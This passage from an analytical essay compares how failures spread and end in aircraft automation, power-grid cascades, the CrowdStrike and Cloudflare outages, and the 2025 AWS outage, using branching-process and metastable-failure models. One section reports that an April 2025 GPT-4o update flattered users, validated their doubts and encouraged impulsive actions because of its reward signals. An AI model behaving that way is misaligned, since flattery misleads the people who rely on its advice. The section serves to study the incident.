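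Investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report's probable cause, which centres on repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the disaster, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more.

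If these critics are right, the two crashes are weaker evidence that MCAS was impossible to contain, but they are still good evidence against relying on people to contain such failures. Lion Air's crew faced several alarms at once and frequent calls from air traffic control while they searched for a checklist, and people make mistakes in these conditions.

### Stopping and recovering

Neither process got around a barrier. Knight's router would have stopped at a working limit, and MCAS could do nothing once the cutout switches were off. The failure also did not spread from the Lion Air aircraft to the Ethiopian one. Both aircraft had the same design flaw, but the second crash required a separate sensor fault. On these points, the cases support the view that a failure without an agent behind it does not actively extend its reach.

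These cases give much less support to the premise that people act in time, and they undermine it in different ways. Knight's staff had about 45 minutes but did not understand the fault, and the firm lost more money each minute. Lion Air's pilots responded within seconds and their corrections worked, but each lasted only until the next activation. Knight could also survive a slow response at a financial loss, whereas an aircraft that has lost too much height cannot recover.

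Switching a system off can also cause problems, even when nothing in the system prevents it. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted Knight's legitimate trading, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to do it. Flight 302's crew used the cutout switches when the stabiliser was already far out of position, which took away the easiest way to correct the trim. To contain such a failure, people have to stop it while they still have the time and means to repair the damage.

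## The 2003 blackout and failures that cascade through power grids

Knight's router and MCAS kept running until people stopped them, but a power grid has protection that acts much faster than people can. A relay measures the voltage and current on a transmission line and disconnects ("trips") the line if the readings are consistent with a short circuit, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. On 14 August 2003, the relays across the north-eastern United States and Ontario worked as designed, but a blackout still spread across an area with about 50 million people.

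### An alarm that failed silently

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout began at FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. Its operators relied on software that raised an alarm whenever equipment left its normal state. Shortly after 14:14, the program stalled while processing one event. New data overflowed its input buffers, and it stopped issuing alarms. The system did not warn the operators of the failure, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

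At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A backup server took over automatically, but it received the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the first server by 15:08, and their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not check with the control room and learned of the alarm problem only when an operator told them at 15:42.

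The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so the operators could have found the trouble by searching their screens. A neighbouring utility, AEP, also phoned them at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem.

### Three lines in 36 minutes

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines tripped after touching trees. Heavier current heats lines and makes them sag, but the task force blamed the trees, which FirstEnergy had let grow into space it should have kept clear. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it tripped.

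The other two were carrying 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, partly because each loss had moved power onto the remaining lines. When the second line tripped, the load on the third rose from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%. To see why the danger grows so quickly, suppose four identical lines share a load and each carries 70% of its capacity. If one trips, the other three carry 93% each. If a second trips, the last two have to carry 140% each.

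Smaller lines then began to fail too, but slowly. One carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. The task force concluded from its modelling that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually interrupted. But FirstEnergy had no system to do this automatically when voltage was low, and for most of the hour its operators did not know they had an emergency.

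### Protection that passed the failure on

At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, Sammis-Star, tripped without touching anything. Its relay divided voltage by current to calculate a quantity called apparent impedance:

Z = V/I.

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply. A severe overload can have the same effect. Voltage at one end of Sammis-Star had dropped to about 91% of normal and the current was about 120% of the line's rating, so Z was roughly three quarters of its value at full rated load. That was low enough to trigger zone 3, a backup setting for detecting short circuits far beyond the end of the line in case closer protection failed.

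Relays with similar settings tripped another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. Each relay protected its own line from damage but left customers' demand unchanged, so the power flowed through other lines instead, raising their current and lowering their voltage. A household fuse, by contrast, contains a fault because it disconnects the appliances that draw the current.

This challenges the premise that a failure has to get past barriers to do more harm. The relays disconnected lines as they were set to, and those disconnections spread the failure. The task force did not blame the relays for starting the blackout, but it was certain that their settings greatly widened and sped it up. Without those settings, overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, which could have given people time to cut demand.

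The worst of the cascade took less than three minutes. At 16:10:38 Cleveland lost its last large link to the east, and power surged around the other side of Lake Erie to reach the city. The surge peaked at 3,700 megawatts where it crossed from Ontario into Michigan. It tripped more lines and broke the region into "islands", areas no longer connected to the rest of the grid.

Power plants also disconnected to protect their equipment, which left less power for the rest of the grid. Only 29 generating units had tripped before the surge. Another 50 tripped in the next seven seconds, and 431 more tripped after the north-east had separated from the rest of the grid. Several tripped while voltage was still at 90% of normal or higher, although the task force saw no reason to set the limit above 80%. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, 265 power plants had shut down. Some parts of the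 United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Why the blackout stopped

No operator stopped the cascade, and the task force thought nobody could have once it was under way. It ended partly because power swings weaken with distance and partly because dense networks of high-voltage lines absorb them better than sparse ones.

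Relays had spread the failure through Ohio and Michigan by disconnecting lines, but the same kind of disconnection also helped to end it. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped early because relays on very long lines are more sensitive to power swings. The remaining links opened a few seconds later, which cut off the north-east and kept the failure out of most of Pennsylvania. The grid to the south and west was mostly unaffected.

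Inside the separated area, each island needed enough generation to meet its demand. Most of New England had enough and kept power. Québec was also safe because almost all its connections were direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency. New York automatically disconnected 10,648 megawatts of demand, but much of the state still lost power because too many generators had already tripped.

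The blackout's boundary therefore fits the argument that failures without an agent stay limited, because there was no agent to look for another way into Pennsylvania once the links had opened. But the boundary depended on the grid's layout, and it enclosed a very large area.

### Estimating R from outage records

Most cascades are too small for anyone to remember, so famous blackouts are a poor guide to the typical cascade. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) used 14 years of records from one North American utility, covering 10,942 automatic line outages.

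They grouped the outages by time. A gap of an hour or more starts a new cascade, since operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, a gap of more than one minute starts a new generation, since the fastest automatic reactions are over within a minute. This gave 6,687 cascades, of which 84% had only one generation.

A branching process treats the outages in each generation as the parents of those in the next. Nobody has to work out which outage caused which. The estimate of R, the average number of further failures per failure, is

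R = (all child outages)/(all parent outages),

where every outage counts as a parent, even if nothing follows it. One cascade that Dobson and colleagues describe had seven outages in six generations over 35 minutes. One outage started it and the other six were children, so for this cascade alone R is 6/7, or about 0.86. Across all the cascades in its data, *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) puts R at 0.28.

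That figure is only approximate. Two lines hit by the same storm ten minutes apart count as parent and child even if neither affected the other, which makes R too high. On the other hand, the records leave out generators, whose disconnections did so much damage in 2003. In about 60% of steps from one generation of outages to the next, the failures reached beyond adjoining lines, and half the steps covered more than 100 miles, so operators who watched only the area around the first failure would miss most of what followed.

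### Why long cascades are not as rare as they should be

If the number of further outages caused by each outage followed a Poisson distribution with a constant average (R) of 0.28, a cascade that began with one outage would reach ten about once in 2,800 times. In the records, about one cascade in 140 (0.7%) reached ten. Part of the gap arises because some cascades begin with several outages at once. The other likely reason is that cascades become harder to stop as they grow.

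Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, measured this using the same utility's records. He calculated the chance that each generation is followed by another, and found that it rises. The number of generations, G, closely follows a Zipf distribution:

P(G = k) = 1/(ζ(s) · kˢ),

where ζ(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best fit is s = 3.02. The table uses s = 3.

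| Generation reached | Chance that another follows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |

R counts outages, not generations, so these percentages are not values of R. The events in Ohio make it plausible that each loss weakens the grid, but the percentages do not prove it. Long cascades may instead have started on bad days, such as stormy ones. Dobson estimates that 3.7% of cascades during storms reach ten generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. The Zipf pattern appears with and without storms, so storms alone do not explain the rise, but other differences between days might.

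A distribution like this is called heavy-tailed, because large events are rare but far more common than one would expect from the small ones. If the chance of continuing stayed at 17%, about one cascade in nine million would reach ten generations. Under the fitted distribution, about one in 200 does, and doubling the length only cuts the probability to about a quarter. Someone who watched 100 cascades would have a better than even chance of seeing none that reached ten generations. Dobson calculates that it takes about 1,000 cascades to estimate the frequency of ones that long to within a factor of 1.5.

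His distribution describes the number of generations in one utility's network, not the number of customers who lose power. But it shows that a long record of small failures is poor evidence that a large one will not happen.

### Large chains with R below 1

A chain with a constant R below 1 always ends. The expected number of failures n generations after the first is Rⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the probability that there are any failures in that generation cannot be higher than Rⁿ. At R = 0.99, the chance that a chain is still going after 500 generations is below 0.7%.

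The total can grow large in the meantime. With Poisson spread and a constant R, the probability that a chain contains exactly n failures is

P(n) = e^(−Rn) · (Rn)^(n−1)/n!.

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance that a chain reaches a given size:

| R | At least 10 failures | At least 100 | At least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.04% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
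| 0.99 | 25% | 7% | 1.7% |

Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 barely changes how often a chain reaches ten failures, but it makes a chain well over a thousand times as likely to reach 1,000.

An average R of 0.28 over 14 years is therefore weak evidence of how failures would spread on a hot afternoon when several lines are already out. In 2003, the rate at which lines and generators tripped rose steeply after 16:09, which suggests that R was above 1 for a minute or two, until the areas that could still fail had lost power or separated from the rest of the grid.

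### Spain and Portugal in 2025

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage in Spain rose too high, whereas in Ohio in 2003 it had fallen as lines became overloaded. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the system's inability to control excess voltage a key factor.

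Protective equipment again helped to spread the failure. Generators disconnect when voltage is too high, but they can then no longer help to hold it down. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage, and such installations are sensitive to it even when the voltage on the main transmission network is within limits.

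Digital Substation, a trade publication, gives the figures for 2025 in this comparison.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the final cascade | about 7 minutes | about 90 seconds |
| Demand interrupted | 61,800 MW | about 31,500 MW |
| Time to restore power | up to 4 days in parts of the US | 16 hours in Spain, 12 in Portugal |

The Iberian blackout interrupted about half as much demand as the 2003 blackout, but no region kept its power as New England had. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) describes a total loss of power in continental Spain and Portugal. Parts of France near the border lost power only briefly. Ninety seconds is far too short for a control room to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and agree on a response, so once the cascade had begun, only automatic measures could realistically have stopped it.

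Spain and Portugal recovered much faster than the grids that failed in 2003. *Expert Panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU's energy regulator ACER, credits hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco. Those two countries could help because the failure had not taken down their grids. The protection that spreads a blackout also makes recovery easier, since a generator that disconnects in time is usually undamaged and can help restart the grid. If the generators had stayed connected until they broke, restoring power could have taken far longer than a few days.

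## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and failures sent through trusted updates

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed after each received the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American security company. The computers did not pass the fault to one another. In the 2003 blackout, by contrast, each failed line pushed power onto the remaining lines, so an engineer could trace the failure across a map.

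This is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share one component, file or supplier. Two AI systems have since failed in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. In November 2025 a file for a machine-learning bot detector stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors.

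### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code, and between versions it sends out channel files, which contain patterns for the sensor to match against activity on the computer. Because channel files are data, not code, CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the program.

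CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to channel file 291, which covers the mechanisms that Windows programs use to exchange data. The written definition allowed a pattern in this file to test 21 properties of an exchange, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The mismatch had been present since CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor in February 2024, and it did no harm for nearly five months.

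The bug stayed hidden because CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the four patterns it released in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor didn't need to look the value up.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required the sensor to check the 21st value. A program called the Content Validator had compared both patterns with the written definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them. CrowdStrike had not run the patterns in the sensor, where the fault would have shown up.

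The sensor stored the memory addresses of the 20 values in a row. To find the 21st, it read the next slot, which held unrelated data, and treated that data as an address. The code's safeguard only caught an address of zero. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the data was neither zero nor a valid memory address, so the sensor's attempt to read from that address failed.

When an ordinary program has this kind of error, only that program crashes, and the user can restart it. CrowdStrike's program ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies accept this risk because kernel software can observe the whole system, can start before most malicious programs, and is hard for attackers to disable.

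Microsoft's hardware laboratory had evaluated and signed CrowdStrike's kernel software, as SecurityWeek points out. But the laboratory tested it with the channel files that existed at the time, so a later file could make the certified code do something nobody had tested.

### Why everyone received it at once

CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to channel files, so a bank that had put off the newest sensor still received file 291, and its computers were at risk if they ran sensor version 7.11 or later.

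CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the patterns without further tests: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of earlier patterns. Only the validator had checked the new patterns. The earlier successes were weak evidence because none of those patterns had used the faulty field.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. If the rate was steady, about 1,800 machines received it each second during those 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or disconnected for the whole period were not affected.

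A staged release sends an update to a small group first and then waits for signs of trouble before it goes further. Suppose an update goes to 1% of machines, then to 10%, and then to all of them, and that staff have a probability d of catching a fault at each of the first two stages. The average share of machines that a faulty update reaches is

F = 0.01d + 0.1d(1 − d) + (1 − d)².

| Chance of catching the fault at each stage | Average share reached |
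|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 10% | 82% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that staging depends on someone recognising the fault. A file that crashes computers belongs near the top of the table, because the first group would drop offline almost immediately. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged release for channel files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

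Staging also slows down channel files, which CrowdStrike had designed for speed. If each of the first two stages lasts six hours, most customers wait twelve hours for protection against a new attack, and a fast attack could do a lot of damage in that time.

### One generation of failures

The outage had an R of zero because no crashed computer caused another to crash. Each of the roughly 8.5 million crashes was therefore a separate chain of one failure. R does not measure how many failures start at once.

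Measures that slow transmission between machines would therefore have been useless. Quarantining a crashed machine would not have protected the others, because they got the same file directly from the supplier. Only measures that reduced the number of first failures could have helped, such as better tests, a staged release or a faster withdrawal of the file.

A shared supplier can also undermine backups. Suppose a hospital has a main computer and a spare, and each fails independently on one day in 1,000. Both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If both also take updates from a supplier that sends out a bad file on one day in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often. For n machines, the chance that all fail on a given day is approximately

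P = c + pⁿ,

where p is the chance that one machine fails by itself and c is the chance of a shared fault. Buying more spares makes pⁿ smaller but doesn't change c. Buying a spare that runs different security software does.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many organisations that use CrowdStrike run critical services. Like the loss of hubs in a network, these crashes did more damage than random ones would have, because the owners of important machines were more likely to have paid for extra protection.

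### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did much less for those that had already crashed. They needed the corrected file, but many crashed again before they could download it.

CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine to let it try to fetch the correction. It strongly recommended a network cable instead of Wi-Fi, because a wired machine gets online sooner. According to BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations*, administrators had to try up to 15 times. The restarts were not really independent, since a machine that always crashed before it could fetch the correction would never recover this way. If they had been independent, each with a 10% chance of success, 15 restarts would have rescued about 79% of machines.

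For those machines, a technician had to start Windows in a restricted mode, find the file and delete it, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. At ten minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take 1.4 million hours of work. The true total was lower because some machines recovered after a restart. Repair still took days after only 78 minutes of distribution, because manual work grows with the number of machines, while sending a file to another million computers takes almost no extra work.

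Virtual machines in the cloud were easier to repair, because an administrator could detach a crashed machine's disk, attach it to a working machine and delete the file. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with before the faulty file was released. The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure could mean either that all the machines had recovered or that a small share were still broken.

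### Cost and hospitals

In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that loss. Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the breakdown in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

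The estimate, published five days after the outage, leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most firms outside the United States. It is about half of one percent of the trillion dollars that Carlsmith uses as his threshold for high-impact harm, so the true cost could be many times higher and still fall far short.

The outage disrupted hospitals in ways that money measures poorly. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff had to switch to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, looked for signs of disruption across the country. Their system was already checking hospitals' internet connections for evidence of ransomware, so they had data from two weeks before the outage as well as two weeks after it.

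The system tested hospitals' public internet addresses every 3 hours and their connections for sharing patient records every 2.5 hours. It covered hospitals that used the records software Epic. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption immediately after the update. The record-sharing connections had about 6 failures a day before the outage, 128 on the day itself and about 10 a day afterwards. The median downtime for organisations whose connections failed was 5.1 hours.

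Four researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They judged that 239 services, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses, directly concerned patients. Another 631 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

The jump from 6 failures to 128 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the figure of 759 hospitals is less certain. A hospital counted as disrupted in the address scans when its number of responding addresses moved unusually far from normal, which would happen at a few hospitals on any day. The scans could also miss a hospital whose bedside computers had all crashed if its public servers still worked. Tully and colleagues did not confirm the disruptions with staff at each hospital or measure whether patients were harmed.

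### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a file its own systems had produced. Its bot detector uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request to a website comes from a person or a program. The model reads a "feature file", which lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare generates a new one every five minutes and sends it across its whole network because operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly.

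Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file retrieved a list of columns without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned a second set of the same columns, so the file contained many duplicates. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features, far above the roughly 60 normally used. The faulty file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of continuing with the previous file.

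The failure was milder but harder to recognise for customers on an older version of the software. They saw no errors, but the bot detector gave every request a score of zero, which made all visitors look like bots. Websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

Cloudflare's first automated test found a problem at 11:31, about three minutes after customers began to see errors. Finding the cause took about two hours. The engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a faulty file only when it ran on a part they had already updated. The network repeatedly recovered and failed as good and bad files alternated. Staff suspected an attack because this pattern is unusual for an internal fault. An attack seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too.

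The database change was released in stages, but this did not contain the failure because the database's output went to the whole network. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake by staging its code but not its channel files. Staging one part of a system offers little protection if another part sends the results to everyone.

Cloudflare stopped the faulty files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. All systems were back to normal at 17:06, after engineers dealt with remaining problems such as a backlog of login attempts. Cloudflare does not say how many people the outage affected, but describes it as the first in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. CyberInsider (2025) reports disruption to thousands of websites and services, including X.

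The recall was possible because the servers could still receive files and Cloudflare could restart their software remotely. Engineers put an earlier, working file into the distribution queue and then restarted the software. But most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page depended on a service that the outage had disabled, so a website owner who wanted to turn off bot blocking might have been unable to.

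### A model that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It did not crash anything. OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and adjusting the models so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Training made agreeable replies more likely without the model needing a plan to win people over.

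OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good because those users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The update belongs near the bottom of the staged-release table because the first group's behaviour gave no sign of a problem.

A check can suffer a common-mode failure when it shares an assumption with the thing it is checking. OpenAI used ratings from users to train the model and again to judge whether people liked the result, so the trial's weakness was closely related to the fault it was supposed to catch. Similarly, CrowdStrike's validator relied on the definition that did not match the sensor's code.

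OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI has not said how many people used the faulty version. In its first post about the problem, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Not all of them would have used GPT-4o during those days, and far fewer would have asked for advice that flattery could make dangerous. If only one weekly user in 10,000 had such a conversation, that would still be 50,000 people.

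Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. The comparison fits the recall particularly well because the model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could replace it without any action by users, although some users later resisted the removal of GPT-4o itself. But restoring the old model could not undo decisions people had already made on the faulty model's advice.

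### When the channel can carry the cure

The three companies sent corrections through the same fast, central channels that had delivered the faulty versions. How well the corrections worked depended on the condition of the systems receiving them.

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | about 8.5 million computers | most of Cloudflare's core traffic | unknown share of 500 million weekly users |
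| First correction or withdrawal | 78 minutes | about 3 hours | about 3 days |
| Recovery | about 99% of sensors online after 10 days | under 6 hours | about 5 days |
| What made recall possible | restarts, then repair by hand | a working file and remote restarts | a change on OpenAI's servers |

CrowdStrike reacted fastest, but its recovery was the slowest because its file had disabled the computers that needed the correction, and those computers belonged to thousands of different organisations. Cloudflare's software also crashed, but its engineers could still access the servers. GPT-4o kept working, which made the update easy to replace, but also meant nothing forced people to notice the fault.

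The receivers accepted the faulty updates because they came from a trusted source, so none of the updates had to get past a barrier. A correction could spread so quickly for the same reason.

A customer who waited a day before accepting any channel file would have avoided the crash on 19 July, but would also get every correction and every defence against a new attack a day late. It is often better to make the receiver more robust, so that it can recover without the channel. A computer that went back to its last working file after two failed starts could have recovered without a connection. CrowdStrike has since added a check that prevents its sensor from reading past the end of the list, and Cloudflare said it would check its configuration files in the same way as files from users.

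## The October 2025 Amazon cloud outage and failures that outlast their cause

Computers that crashed because of CrowdStrike's file worked again once they had the corrected version. A persistent failure continues after its original cause has gone. On 20 October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, repaired the fault behind a large outage in a little over two and a half hours, but some services took almost 12 hours more to recover.

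### An empty address record

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. Amazon's own automation emptied DynamoDB's DNS record for the Northern Virginia region, according to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

A program called the DNS Planner regularly makes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to one address after another. An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts.

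Late on 19 October one Enactor ran into unusual delays, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date. A second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and was starting to delete old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted because it was many generations out of date. The deletion removed every address from the record and left all the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

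| Pacific time | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | The record loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers trace the outage to the record |
| 1:15 a.m. | 1 h 27 min | Temporary fixes bring back key internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit new work and begin restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | 5 h 40 min | New virtual servers begin to start again |
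| 10:36 a.m. | 10 h 48 min | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min | The virtual server service is back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | 14 h 32 min | The main outage ends |

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy during the outage, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use those copies. But many popular products relied on the affected services. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

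### Work that kept timing out

Amazon's EC2 service runs customers' virtual servers on many physical machines. A management program holds a "lease" on each machine and checks the machine every few minutes to keep the lease active. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while the record was empty. EC2 could not start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

At 2:25 a.m. the program began to set up new leases. There were so many that the work timed out before it finished, and each attempt that timed out added more work to the queue. Although DynamoDB was working again, the program made no progress, a state Amazon describes as "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies. They cleared the queues by limiting incoming requests and restarting some of the machines that ran the program.

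New virtual servers then started, but many could not connect properly because another program had a backlog of network settings to send out. Amazon's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, started using some of these servers too early. Health checks on the servers alternately failed and passed, and automation took healthy equipment out of service whenever a check failed, much as relays in Ohio had disconnected lines that had no short circuit. The changing results also overloaded the system that ran the checks. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal of equipment.

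Work that kept timing out accounted for only part of the 12 hours. The lease program was stuck for 1 hour 49 minutes before engineers found the right remedy. The network backlog behaved more like an ordinary long queue. Some of the later errors came from limits that engineers had imposed and did not begin to relax until 11:23 a.m.

### Metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this pattern a metastable failure. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload. At a higher load it is vulnerable, meaning it works normally until some event, the trigger, overloads it. The overload may then create extra work, which can keep the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

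Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote the paper, compares this to a cereal box that falls over after a slight jolt but takes more effort to stand up again. He told Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, that he would not be surprised if the outage was at least partly metastable. Amazon's description of the leases fits the definition well. Brooker (2021) thinks the 2021 paper overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research are already familiar with such problems.

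The extra work often comes from retries. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and receives 70. Each client waits up to three seconds for an answer before trying again, and makes at most three attempts. If the service stalls for two seconds, 140 requests pile up, but each still gets an answer within three seconds. The service has spare capacity for 30 requests a second, so it clears the queue in about five seconds.

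If the stall lasts five seconds, clients start to give up and retry. By the end of the stall, the queue holds 490 requests, including retries, and the service takes 4.9 seconds to process them. A new request joins the back of the queue, so its answer arrives almost two seconds after its client stops waiting. The client tries again, and the service later processes both attempts.

Soon each request arrives three times, so the load is 3 × 70 = 210 requests a second. The service works at full speed, but every answer comes too late to be useful, and the queue grows by 110 requests a second. Without retries, the same stall would have left a queue of 350 requests, which the service would have cleared in about 12 seconds.

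Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derive a safe level of load. If C is the system's capacity and w is the most by which retries can multiply the load, the system always recovers when its normal load is below

L = C/w.

Their full formula also covers overloads that reduce capacity. In the example, L is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. To recover without other changes, the operator has to turn away more than half of the customers, although the service could normally handle all of them. Turning away more customers speeds up recovery. After a minute the backlog is about 6,600 requests, which would take about 11 minutes to clear at 30 new requests a second, but little more than a minute with none.

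A failure can persist even when R is below 1. In the example, each request leads to three failed attempts, and the last two are retries, each triggered by the failure before it. Counting only retries, R is 2/3, so every chain of retries ends. The overload continues because new requests keep joining a queue that is already too long.

### How easily it starts

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database. They ran three copies at about 6,200 requests a second and cut the main copy's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. The rate of successful requests fell by about 90% and did not recover before the 500-second test ended. When they shortened the cut to nine seconds or reduced it to 78%, the database recovered shortly afterwards. It also recovered from the original cut when handling only about 4,200 requests a second.

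A service may therefore recover from many brief faults and then fail to recover from one that is only slightly longer, so a good record is weak evidence of safety, as it was for power grids. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to find out in advance when a service is vulnerable.

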